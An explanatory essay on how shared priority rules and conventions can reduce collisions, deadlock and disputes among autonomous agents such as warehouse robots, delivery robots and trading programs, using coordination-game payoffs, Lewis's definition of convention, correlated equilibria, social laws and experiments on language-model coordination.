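# Shared priority rules for AI agents that meet in markets and logistics

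## Coordination games: when two agents want the same thing at once

A priority rule settles which of several parties that want the same thing goes first. Drivers follow such rules at junctions, and stock exchanges apply them to orders at the same price. The rules now also matter to autonomous agents, which are programs, robots or vehicles that choose their own actions on behalf of an owner. Examples are warehouse robots, delivery drones, trading programs, and software that books transport or buys goods. A firm that owns every robot in a building can let one central computer schedule them all. Agents of different firms usually have no such computer, and two of them may enter the same aisle or claim the same loading slot in the same second. The question is whether a clear priority rule shared by all of them would reduce the resulting collisions, jams and disputes. Game theory, the mathematical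 study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for this question.

### Two robots in an aisle

Two robots from different firms meet in a warehouse aisle one robot wide. Each can go, which means driving on, or wait, which means holding back to let the other through. They choose at the same moment and exchange no messages. If both go, they jam, someone has to come and clear them, and each owner loses 10. If one goes and the other waits, the first gains 3 and the second gains 1, since it loses some time but then has a clear aisle. If both wait, nothing happens and each gets 0. A payoff table sets this out, with robot A's payoff first in each cell:

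| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both robots go, either would gain 11 by waiting instead, so this is not an equilibrium. Both waiting is not one either, because either robot would gain 3 by going. If A goes and B waits, A would drop from 3 to 0 by waiting, and B from 1 to −10 by going, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds if B goes and A waits. Each robot prefers the equilibrium in which it goes. A situation like this, with several equilibria and a best action that depends on what the other agent does, is a coordination game.

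The exact numbers matter less than their order. In *Coordination*, a chapter on drivers who reach a crossroads together, Sugden (2005) ranks the outcomes in the same way: best to keep one's speed while the other slows, next best to slow alone, worse if both slow and priority is still unsettled, and worst if neither slows. Game theorists call this a leader game. In the better-known game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves alone is humiliated. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* sets out both orderings, which differ only in that a player in chicken would rather both give way than give way alone. A robot waiting in the aisle is better off if the other one goes than if both wait, so even the robot that gives way benefits from somebody going first.

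### Why identical robots cannot reason their way out

Now suppose the two robots run the same software and have the same view of the aisle. A should go if B will wait, and wait if B will go. To predict B, A has to work out what B expects A to do, but B is doing the same calculation about A, so if A decides to go, B will too.

A small theorem in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) states that two users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm with the same input get the highest possible payoff in a game that rewards matching and the lowest possible in a game that rewards differing. In the aisle, identical deterministic robots can only both go or both wait, and neither outcome is an equilibrium. A cleverer program does not help, because both robots run it. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey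 of robots in doorways and corridors, describes the physical counterpart, in which symmetric robots contending for a space that holds only one may deadlock or oscillate if nothing breaks the symmetry.

A situation close to the aisle game occurred on a narrow pavement in Balashikha, near Moscow, where two courier robots met bumper to bumper and froze, according to *Роботы-курьеры устроили дорожный беспредел в Балашихе* on the Russian news site vse42.ru. The robots are programmed to back off in turn, but they had too little room to manoeuvre, and both tried to give way at the same moment. The operator keeps staff on watch who can take control remotely in such cases.

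Identical robots can still end up doing different things if each chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that B goes. If A goes, its expected payoff is −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 13*p*. If A waits, its expected payoff is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or *p*. If one action had a higher expected payoff, A would always choose it, so A randomises only when the two payoffs are equal. Setting them equal gives 3 − 13*p* = *p*, so *p* = 3/14, or about 21%. The same calculation for B shows that A also goes with probability 3/14. This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, called "mixed" because each robot mixes its two actions.

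In the mixed equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 3/14, and the two coordinate poorly. Both go in (3/14)², or 4.6%, of meetings, and both wait in (11/14)², or 61.7%. Exactly one goes in the remaining third. Each robot's average payoff is 0.21, compared with 2 if they took turns going first. A larger penalty for jams doesn't improve coordination. If the penalty were 100 instead of 10, each robot would go with probability 3/104, and both would wait in 94% of meetings.

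Knowing that it faces its twin would help a robot recover very little of the 2 on offer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models players who give some weight to the assumption that a similar counterpart will change its strategy in step with theirs. With zero weight, the aisle robots are back at a probability of 3/14. With full weight, each robot picks the common probability that is best for the pair, 1/7, but still earns only 0.29.

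### What copies of a language model do

Identical reasoners are a practical problem because developers can copy software at almost no cost. Researchers can study the problem with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and many software agents. Ballestero and colleagues put twelve open questions, such as "name a city", to 16 models and 301 people. They rewarded some for giving the same answer as an unseen partner and others for giving a different one. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, against 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, against 9% for pairs of different models and about 4% for people. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the copies being alike. Copies matched this often even though the models' written reasoning often contained the right idea, which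 was to choose something obscure.

Those answers date from November 2025, and newer models can do much better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of thirteen models play single rounds without communication. They scored the play from −1 (worst joint outcome) through 0 (an equilibrium baseline) to 1 (best joint outcome). In games that reward choosing different actions, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1. Copies that receive the same input and randomise independently cannot average much above 0 in such a game, however capable they are, so something must have distinguished the successful copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels would be enough if they reached the models, although the paper describes the copies as having no player index to break the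 tie. If this reading is right, the better models succeeded by noticing and using a difference between the copies rather than by reasoning their way past the symmetry.

### Three kinds of coordination game

Coordination games differ in what the agents have to agree on and in whether they care how the matter is settled.

In pure coordination, the agents only need to match. Two robots meeting in an aisle wide enough for both can pass if they both keep right or both keep left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Either side works equally well for both robots. Two trading programs that need a common message format face the same problem. Identical robots do well here because the same program gives both the same answer. Two agents that don't know each other and pick at random among *n* options match, on average, only once in *n* tries.

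Deciding who goes first is harder because the agents prefer different solutions. Each robot in the narrow aisle would rather wait than jam, but would most like to go first. The textbook case is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. In a market version, two firms' agents both profit from closing a deal on the same settlement system, but each prefers its own firm's system. Any proposal for settling such a game also decides which agent gets the outcome it likes less.

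In other coordination games, all agents do best by choosing differently and do not much care who gets what. Suppose two lorries must each pick one of five equally good unloading slots at a dock that handles one lorry at a time. Each of the twenty ways of giving them different slots is an equilibrium. Random choice works fairly well for two lorries, which avoid each other four times in five, but it fails quickly as numbers grow. If five lorries pick at random among five slots, they all end up in different ones less than 4% of the time. Identical deterministic lorries would all pick the same slot. In September 2026 ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* reported a pile-up of that general kind, in which several robots of the delivery company Coco rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and blocked the pavement. The company blamed a deployment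 error and did not explain further.

The narrow aisle combines the last two difficulties. The robots have to choose differently, and they do care which of them does what.

### Two games with another difficulty

In a zero-sum game one side gains exactly what the other loses, as when two agents haggle over how to split a fixed discount. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in a two-player game of this kind, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium is guaranteed a certain payoff whatever the other does, so a developer can perfect the agent without knowing whom it will meet. Coordination games offer no such guarantee. "Go" is one robot's part of an equilibrium, but a robot that plays it loses 10 if the other robot also plays "go". The most that an aisle robot can secure on average, whatever its partner does, is 0.21, by going once in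 fourteen meetings. This is as much as it earns in the mixed equilibrium, where both robots play a best response to each other.

The prisoner's dilemma is a different case. Suppose two carriers' agents label parcels for a shared sorting line, and each can label honestly or mark everything urgent. If both label honestly, each gets 2. If only one inflates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both inflate, each gets 1. Inflating pays better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to inflate, even though both would do better if both were honest. Each agent can predict what the other will do, but each gains by breaking any agreement to be honest. A convention is therefore a weak remedy for the parcels. It is a more plausible one in the aisle, where an agreement that A goes first holds by itself once both robots expect it.

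### The forms of conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" only for agents with different goals, and call failures between agents with the same goal "miscoordination". A wider definition of conflict is more useful for priority rules. Here it means any outcome in which two agents that want the same thing collide, block each other, both wait needlessly, or dispute who has it.

The simplest conflict of this kind is a collision, which Chandra and colleagues define as the moment when two robots occupy overlapping spaces. Trading programs don't occupy physical space, but they have a similar conflict when two orders claim the last unit in stock.

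Deadlock is a state in which each agent waits for another and none can move. Computer scientists illustrate it with philosophers around a table who have one fork between each pair of neighbours and need two forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at once, they are stuck. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had groups of five copies of a language model play the philosophers. When all acted simultaneously, the groups deadlocked in 25% of runs with the best of five models and in 90% with the worst. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. The samples were small, at 20 to 30 runs each, and the best model was not clearly worse than chance. Still, that random agents did no worse than any of the models suggests that it helps when agents don't all make the same choice. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) describes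 deadlocks on the road as ending when one party proceeds or takes another path, but a narrow aisle has no other path.

Needless waiting occurs when the way is free and nobody takes it. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two delivery robots that stood face to face on a Hollywood pavement for half a minute before one backed out. Needless waiting can be hard to distinguish from deadlock. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari let their philosophers act one at a time, three of the five models stopped deadlocking, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, largely because its copies kept choosing to wait until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

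A dispute is a disagreement about entitlement, as when two agents each claim the right of way or each hold a confirmation for the same delivery slot. It can arise without contact and may continue after the meeting, since somebody has to decide who was in the right. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish a driver who gives up the right of way from one who goes without having it, and both descriptions make sense only if a rule assigns the right to someone. The aisle game as described so far has no such rule, so its robots can jam or dither but cannot yet have a dispute.

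## Conventions and priority rules, and why they should reduce conflict

Suppose all the robots in the warehouse follow the rule that the northbound robot goes first in a narrow aisle. A is heading north and B is heading south. Even if both run the same program, only A meets the rule's condition, so A goes and B waits. Neither has to work out what the other expects. A rule favouring southbound robots would work equally well, as long as both robots followed it.

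### Lewis's definition of a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of such arrangements in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone acts in that way.
2. Everyone expects the others to do so.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same order.
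4. Everyone wants general conformity, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, of which the same would be true.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The northbound rule meets the first two conditions if every fleet adopts it and expects the others to keep it. The fourth condition is stronger than equilibrium, because each robot must also prefer that the other conform. This holds in the aisle, where A is better off if B waits and B is better off if A goes. The southbound rule is the alternative that a convention requires.

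The third condition fits less well, because each robot would rather go than wait. The encyclopedia calls such cases impure coordination problems. Its example is a dropped telephone call, where each party would like the other to ring back and pay but would rather pay than not talk. In the warehouse, the robots' preferences differ less over time, because a robot that heads north now will head south later, so it has little reason to favour either rule.

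Common knowledge is the most demanding part of the definition, and its critics include the game theorist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Richard Moore. The aisle robots can coordinate with less. If *q* is A's confidence that B will wait, A's expected payoff is 3*q* − 10(1 − *q*) from going and 1 − *q* from waiting, so A should go if *q* is above 11/14, or about 79%. B should wait if it thinks the chance that A will go is above 3/14, or about 21%. A published rule and a decent record of compliance could give both robots that much confidence without requiring each to know that the other knows the rule, and so on indefinitely.

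### Differences that both agents can see

Lewis's definition doesn't explain how two agents settle on a convention. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a theory that selects an equilibrium by reasoning alone. According to the encyclopedia, it prescribes a random choice for two friends who must choose the same one of two equally good restaurants. Because the payoffs don't favor either restaurant, something else has to break the tie.

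Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not confer, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point, and it can help people coordinate without communicating. When robots meet in an aisle, the feature that stands out has to single out one of them, such as being the only one carrying a load.

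Language models can use focal points of this kind. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested them on a board game in which two players each decide which of them should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The obvious answer is to give each disk to the nearer player. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, when matched against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment, did about as well as a strategy that always follows this rule.

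The same models did worse when the focal point depended on culture. Humans clearly outperformed them on one set of matching questions, first put to people in Nottingham. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then took the first option on its list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order and this tie-break is useless if the partner has a different list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to human level, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Most of these results come from open-weight models that newer systems have overtaken, so the results may understate what current agents can do. However, Margaret Gilbert's objection to Schelling applies to any model. An agent that notices an option stands out has no reason to choose it unless it also expects its partner to choose it.

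Robert Aumann's answer is to have both agents act on a signal. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), a combination of actions is chosen at random, and each player receives its own part as a suggestion. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. For the two robots in the aisle, one coin toss that both see is enough. On heads A goes and B waits, and on tails the reverse. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) works through a similar signal for two drivers at a junction. In that example, a driver who stops loses the same amount whether or not the other moves, but either driver still loses more by disobeying the signal than by obeying it.

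Aumann's signals can also be private, and in some games this raises the players' average payoff. In his example, a game of chicken, a player gets 7 for going alone, 6 if both give way, 2 for giving way alone and 0 if neither does. A public coin toss gives each player an average of 4.5. The average rises to 5 if chance instead picks each of the three outcomes without a crash a third of the time, and each player learns only its own move. The gain comes from the cases in which both give way. In the aisle, two waiting robots get nothing, so private signals would do no better than a public one.

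Aumann also proves that if players start from the same probabilities, and each always maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, their combined play forms a correlated equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the random choice that earns the aisle robots 0.21 each is also a correlated equilibrium. Rational robots could keep choosing that way indefinitely, and they need a particular signal to move them to a better equilibrium. A signal doesn't help in every game, however. Aumann points out that in the prisoner's dilemma a player always does better to ignore a suggestion to cooperate, so a coin toss would not stop the two carriers from marking all their parcels urgent.

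The biologist John Maynard Smith described a way to break ties without a random choice. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource, and each can fight or yield. A "bourgeois" animal fights if it already occupies the place and yields if it does not. Two bourgeois animals never fight, provided both can tell who was there first. Under the same rule, a robot already in an aisle keeps going and a robot at the entrance waits.

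By Lewis's definition, the occupancy rule is a convention in the aisle, where the waiting robot wants the other to go, but not in hawk-dove, where an animal that follows the rule would rather the others always yielded. The rule also works only where an intruder does worse by fighting than by yielding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of hawk-dove, an intruder gets 0 by yielding to an occupant and ½ by fighting it, so the intruder should fight. An intruder in the aisle has no reason to press on, because that would cause a jam.

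A priority rule can use a difference between the robots that both can observe, such as which one is carrying a load, which one was there first, their compass headings, or the result of a coin toss. The rule turns that difference into different actions. A difference that only one robot can observe does not help. If A is late for a delivery and B cannot tell, A may decide to go, but B has no reason to wait.

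### What a shared rule is worth

Over many meetings, a robot heads north about half the time. Under the northbound rule, it gets 3 when it heads north and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 2. No other arrangement could give the pair more than this rule does, because their combined payoff of 4 is the highest in the table. Without a rule, each robot averages 0.21 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

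Because the rule always picks one of the game's two equilibria, neither robot gains by breaking it. The robot with the right of way would lose 3 by waiting, and the other would lose 11 by going. With these payoffs, the robot that has to wait has the stronger reason to comply, even though it seems to get the worse deal. A robot that always had to wait would still earn 1 per meeting, nearly five times what it gets from random choice. This holds only if the aisle is clear once the other robot has passed. If a stream of robots with the right of way follows, the waiting robot may never get its turn.

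### Norms, laws, message formats and controllers

A convention works because each agent would lose by departing from it alone. Other arrangements can produce the same orderly aisle for different reasons.

A norm backed by sanctions adds a penalty that other agents impose. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, illustrate the difference with people who keep right on a pavement. While this is only a convention, the penalty for breaking it is bumping into people. Once it has become a social norm, people may keep right even on an empty street at night. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, since someone who breaks one acts against everyone's preferences, including their own. Gilbert replied that this shows a tendency, not a necessary connection. The distinction matters most where agents have no interest in obeying without sanctions. This is true of the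 carriers with their urgent labels, but not of the robots in the aisle.

A law comes from an institution, states penalties for violations, and binds an agent whether or not others obey. Mellema and colleagues also describe "regimented" norms, which someone enforces so effectively that violation becomes impossible, as when a school puts up a barrier so that parents can't park out front. A warehouse gate that admits one robot at a time would be another example.

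In computer science, a social law is a set of restrictions that designers adopt before the agents start to operate. Each programmer obeys the restrictions and may assume that all the others do. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed the idea as a middle course. At one extreme, a single programmer writes the software for every robot and has to foresee all their interactions. At the other, programmers do as they like, and the robots resolve each clash through a supervisor or negotiation, which could overwhelm the supervisor or require negotiation at every step. A law that robots keep to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without a supervisor or negotiation.

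Such laws can be too restrictive. The simplest law in the paper makes every robot follow one fixed loop through the entire grid. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of *n* by *n* squares a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a nearby square. A more flexible law includes a priority rule for junctions. The robot that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. The second clause is a tie-break, which decides the order when a priority rule's main test does not separate the agents.

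Early work on social laws assumed that agents would obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when agents have different designers, some laws might be irrational to follow. A social law that each designer would keep as long as the others did is also a convention. The northbound rule is a convention, but a law requiring honest parcel labels would not be, because some designers would break it even if the others kept it.

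A common message format settles how agents communicate but not who goes first. Two robots using the same format can each send a valid claim to the same aisle. Even a full negotiation protocol leaves many decisions to the agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare a protocol to the rules of chess, which limit a player's moves without choosing among them. A priority rule decides which agent goes first, though agents may still need to exchange messages to apply it, for instance when one robot cannot see whether the other is carrying a load.

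A central controller removes the need for agents to predict one another, because one computer decides for all of them. However, owners have to hand over control. The calculation also becomes harder as the number of agents grows, a weakness of centralised methods that Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*. A coordinator can also work without the power to give orders. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) describes one that draws up a joint plan for airlines in a shared queue and privately recommends to each one its part. Compliance is voluntary but, as with Aumann's signal, the coordinator chooses recommendations that each airline does best to follow.

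### The argument in five premises

The case for shared priority rules can now be stated exactly. A rule reduces conflict if:

1. It gives the right of way to exactly one agent in every meeting.
2. All the agents see the facts on which it depends alike.
3. All of them hold the same rule.
4. Each agent does better by obeying than by disobeying, so long as it expects the others to obey.
5. Settling each meeting in this way does not create worse conflict elsewhere.

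The first three premises ensure that both agents reach the same verdict, and the fourth ensures that they act on it. Exactly one agent then goes, so they do not collide or block each other, neither waits while the way is free, and they have nothing to dispute. The fifth premise extends the conclusion from a single meeting to the whole warehouse. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise, and each of the five can fail.

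The occupancy rule fails the first premise if two robots enter the aisle from opposite ends at the same moment, because each can count itself the occupant. A rule that favours loaded robots doesn't settle which goes first when both are loaded. One remedy is to rank all the agents in a fixed order. Sun and colleagues single out a convention of this type as simple, general and effective at keeping agents safe.

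Whether agents agree on the facts depends on what they can perceive. Shoham and Tennenholtz offer the fixed loop for robots with no sensors, and the first-come rule for robots that can detect others one square away. Even robots with good sensors may disagree about which arrived first when they arrive a tenth of a second apart. Two robots meeting head-on are much less likely to disagree about which of them faces north.

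Suppose A's firm gives priority to northbound robots, B's firm gives priority to loaded ones, and exactly one of the two robots is loaded. Each rule is clear and each robot applies its own correctly, but if heading and load are unrelated, the rules give priority to different robots in half their meetings. Both robots go if A is northbound and B is loaded, and both wait if B is northbound and A is loaded.

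Designers as well as agents need an incentive to follow a priority rule. Zlotkin and Rosenschein want interaction rules to be stable, meaning that no company has an incentive to rebuild its agents to behave differently. A firm's willingness to adopt a rule is limited evidence of stability, because a rule can be worth accepting in advance and still tempt an agent to deviate once it learns what it has to do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls such arrangements "quasi-conventions". The northbound rule is more stable, because even a robot that has just learned that it must wait would do worse by going.

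The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when every agent follows the rule. If four robots reach a crossing from four sides and each gives way to the one on its right, none can move. Rules can also be safe but inefficient. Sun and colleagues observe that a fixed rule rarely gives the best solution in all cases, and that adding a collision-avoidance rule on top of a learned program can cause deadlocks, because the program did not learn to account for the rule.

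### What disagreement costs

A rule that falls a little short of the premises may still be much better than none. For the second and third premises, we can use the aisle game to calculate exactly how much a shortfall matters. Let the disagreement rate *d* be the share of meetings in which the two robots disagree about who goes first, either because they saw different facts or because they hold different rules. Assume that each robot always acts on its own conclusion, and that half of the disagreements end with both going and half with both waiting, as in the example of the two firms.

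In a share 1 − *d* of meetings the robots agree, and each earns 2 on average. In a share *d*/2 both go and each loses 10. In another *d*/2 both wait and each gets 0. The average payoff is

2(1 − *d*) − 10(*d*/2) + 0(*d*/2) = 2 − 7*d*.

Each percentage point of disagreement therefore lowers a robot's average payoff by 0.07 per meeting. The table compares several disagreement rates with the mixed equilibrium of robots that have no rule.

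| | Average payoff | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.21 | 4.6% | 61.7% |
| Rule, *d* = 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Rule, *d* = 5% | 1.65 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Rule, *d* = 9.2% | 1.36 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Rule, *d* = 25.5% | 0.21 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Rule, *d* = 50% | −1.5 | 25% | 25% |

The rule earns less than random choice once 2 − 7*d* falls below 3/14, which happens when the disagreement rate *d* passes 25/98, or about 25.5%. It causes more jams than random choice once *d*/2 exceeds (3/14)², which happens at about 9.2%. Between these thresholds the robots earn more with the rule but also jam more often, because without it they spend most meetings waiting for each other, which is unproductive but safe. An owner who cares mainly about throughput could accept a disagreement rate of 15%, but a safety inspector should not. The two firms with different rules have a disagreement rate of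 50%, so they would do better to scrap both rules and let the robots randomise.

Robots that knew how often their verdicts conflicted would abandon the rule somewhat before it stopped being beneficial. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, studies players of chicken who each see a signal to stop or go. Following the signal is rational only if the two signals conflict rarely enough. In the aisle, a robot whose verdict is "go" meets a partner with the same verdict in a share *d* of cases. Going earns it 3 − 13*d* and waiting earns it *d*, so it should stop following the verdict once *d* passes 3/14, or 21.4%. A robot whose verdict is "wait" should obey until *d* reaches 78.6%, so as conflicts become more common, the robots with the right of way would abandon the rule first.

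All these thresholds depend on the penalty for a jam. If the penalty is 100 instead of 10, the rule earns less than random choice once *d* passes 3.8%, and it causes more jams once *d* passes 0.17%, or one meeting in 600. Robots without a rule become very cautious when the penalty is high. A rule encourages them to go, so they must almost never disagree about it if they are to cause as few jams as they would without it.

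These results also depend on the even split between jams and needless waits. If every disagreement ended with both robots waiting, the average payoff would be 2 − 2*d*. The rule would never cause a jam, and it would earn more than random choice until *d* reached 89%. A designer can get closer to this outcome by having a robot wait whenever it is unsure of its reading, for example when two arrival times are too close to separate. This does not help against a partner that confidently applies a different rule. If each firm programs its robots to go first whenever they meet a competitor's, both robots are certain they should go, and every meeting between the two fleets ends in a jam.

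## How conventions form when nobody sets the rule

A convention can arise without anyone proposing it. A population of agents may come to act the same way if they meet often, remember how their meetings went and repeat what worked, even though each agent deals with only one other at a time. If this happened quickly and reliably, warehouse operators and regulators could leave the agents to work out the right of way themselves.

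### How an early lead grows

Suppose ten robots share an aisle wide enough for two to pass. Six keep right, four keep left, and they meet in random pairs. A robot that keeps right matches five of the other nine, so it passes smoothly in 56% of its meetings, while one that keeps left matches only three and passes smoothly in 33%. The left-keepers therefore have more reason to switch. Once two of them have switched, the success rates are 78% for right-keepers and 11% for left-keepers, so the remaining two have even more reason to follow.

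Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied agents that follow a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent changes its action only if another action has earned it more in total over the meetings it remembers. If a smooth pass earns 1 point and a block loses 1, an agent that has kept left and remembers one pass and two blocks has a total of −1 for keeping left. Its total for keeping right, which it has not tried, is 0, so it switches. They proved that the rule leads to a convention in a certain class of games. They then simulated a simple matching game to see how the result depends on the agents' memory and on how often they reconsider their actions.

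The narrow aisle is harder because the robots there have to act differently from each other. They can learn to do so only if each robot learns separately for each position, for instance by keeping one set of scores for meetings when it is heading north and another for when it is heading south. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) uses a suitable update rule for simulated cars. After each meeting, the score of the action taken becomes 80% of its old value plus 20% of the payoff from that meeting.

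The rule is easy to work through by hand with the aisle game's payoffs. Suppose all northbound robots pool their experience, all southbound robots do the same, and every score starts at 0. In the first meeting, the northbound robot goes and the southbound one waits, by chance.

| Meeting | Northbound | Southbound | Northbound score for going | Southbound score for going | Southbound score for waiting |
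|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | waits | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | goes | waits | 1.08 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | goes | waits | 1.46 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | goes | goes | −0.83 | −2.00 | 0.49 |
| 5 | waits | waits | −0.83 | −2.00 | 0.39 |

In the second and third meetings each side takes the action with the higher score, and the gap widens. In the fourth, the southbound robot experiments by going, which causes a jam. The jam lowers the northbound score for going below the score for waiting, which is still 0, and in the fifth meeting both robots wait. They will keep waiting until one of them experiments again. The northbound side would need two successful attempts at going to lift its score back above zero, while the southbound side would need three to take over, so the northbound side still has part of its early lead. After nine smooth meetings in a row, the northbound score for going would have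 reached 2.60, and a single jam would lower it only to 0.08, which is not enough to upset the arrangement.

### Young's model of adaptive play

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) presents a model called adaptive play. Each agent asks about a random sample of recent meetings, most of them between other agents, and chooses the best reply to what it learns. Agents occasionally make mistakes. They don't need to know what others know, so the model does not need the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires.

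The confidence thresholds for the narrow aisle are 79% for going and 21% for waiting, so a northbound robot that samples four past meetings goes only if the southbound robot waited in all four. A southbound robot waits if the northbound robot went in even one. Suppose the northbound robot went first in four consecutive meetings by luck. If the next two robots both happen to sample those four, the northbound one goes and the southbound one waits, which adds a fifth meeting of the same kind. As older meetings drop out of the record, more samples contain only meetings where the northbound robot went first. Eventually all samples do, and no robot has a reason to act differently.

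Mistakes can end even this state. If one southbound robot goes when it should have waited, any northbound robot that samples that meeting will wait. If four northbound robots in a row sample it and wait, a southbound robot may sample those four meetings, go, and start the opposite convention. Larger samples make this much less likely. With samples of forty, at least nine southbound robots would have to make the mistake around the same time.

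Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, agents typically spend almost all their time in one equilibrium over the long run. The narrow aisle is an exception. Its two conventions are mirror images and equally hard to leave, so the model predicts long periods under each.

### Right of way learned in simulation

Around 2020, two groups of researchers let simulated cars discover traffic rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, rewarded each car for reaching its destination and penalised it for crashing or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for slow or jerky driving. Both cars in a crash received the same penalty, whichever was at fault. The cars received traffic light signals only as numbers and had to learn what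 the numbers meant. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, and the experimenters deleted some of its readings at random.

At a junction modelled on a real one, the trained cars followed first-come order 85.25% of the time, plus or minus 8.9 points. They also learned to stop at lights, and in some experiments they sorted themselves into lanes. Cars with full information drove aggressively. The cars relied more on lanes and lights when the road was crowded or the sensors were poor, although training went badly when three quarters of the readings were missing. This pattern fits the idea that a convention replaces information, since a car that cannot see what the others are doing benefits more from knowing what they usually do.

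A rule that fails in about 15% of cases would be a poor basis for right of way. The figure may overstate the problem, since it is based on the order in which any two cars arrive and leave, even if their paths don't cross. A more serious limitation is that all the cars ran the same neural network, and cars from separate manufacturers might not have settled on the same convention.

Mashayekhi and colleagues built a simpler junction out of grid cells. Two cars about to enter the same cell could each go or stop, and they learned by the update rule described above. The cars experimented a lot at first, but once a car had faced the same situation sixty times, it experimented in only about 5% of cases. With equal traffic in both directions, north-south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs and east-west cars in the other 492, about the split expected by chance. When north-south traffic was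 30% heavier, the east-west cars learned to stop, which is more efficient because fewer cars have to wait.

With the heavier north-south traffic, collisions fell sharply only after about 20,000 ticks, a tick being the time a car needs to advance one cell. That is more than a thousand times as long as an unobstructed trip, which takes 19 ticks. Each car also helped newcomers travelling in the same direction by passing on its experience, and the model assumes that it did so truthfully. Rival firms might not help each other this way. Sugawara, in *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, found that learning agents do develop conventions for settling conflicts, but that how stable and efficient these are depends on the payoffs.

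### Language models and the naming game

More recent experiments have used populations of language models. A language model can take part without retraining by reading a record of its recent meetings and adjusting its next choice. The standard test is the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in the 1990s. Two agents each propose a name, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings and cannot see the rest of the population.

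The naming game rewards players for picking the same name, so it is closer to the earlier question of which priority rule to use. If the names are "northbound first" and "loaded first", two robots that pick the same name share a rule. The game does not model the robots deciding who goes first, since that requires one to go and the other to wait.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of language models played this game with randomly chosen partners. The groups settled on shared names without central coordination. They also showed strong collective biases towards particular names, even when the individual agents appeared to have none.

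A bias of this kind can arise if agents respond unevenly to failure. Suppose agents with an empty memory choose J and K equally often, but after a mismatch 30% of J-users switch and only 20% of K-users do. Every hundred mismatches then moves a net ten agents from J to K. A developer who tested one agent at a time, with no history, would find no bias. Developers can find the asymmetry by recording how likely a model is to choose each name for every possible state of its memory. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses such records from four models to simulate groups that would be too expensive to run with live models.

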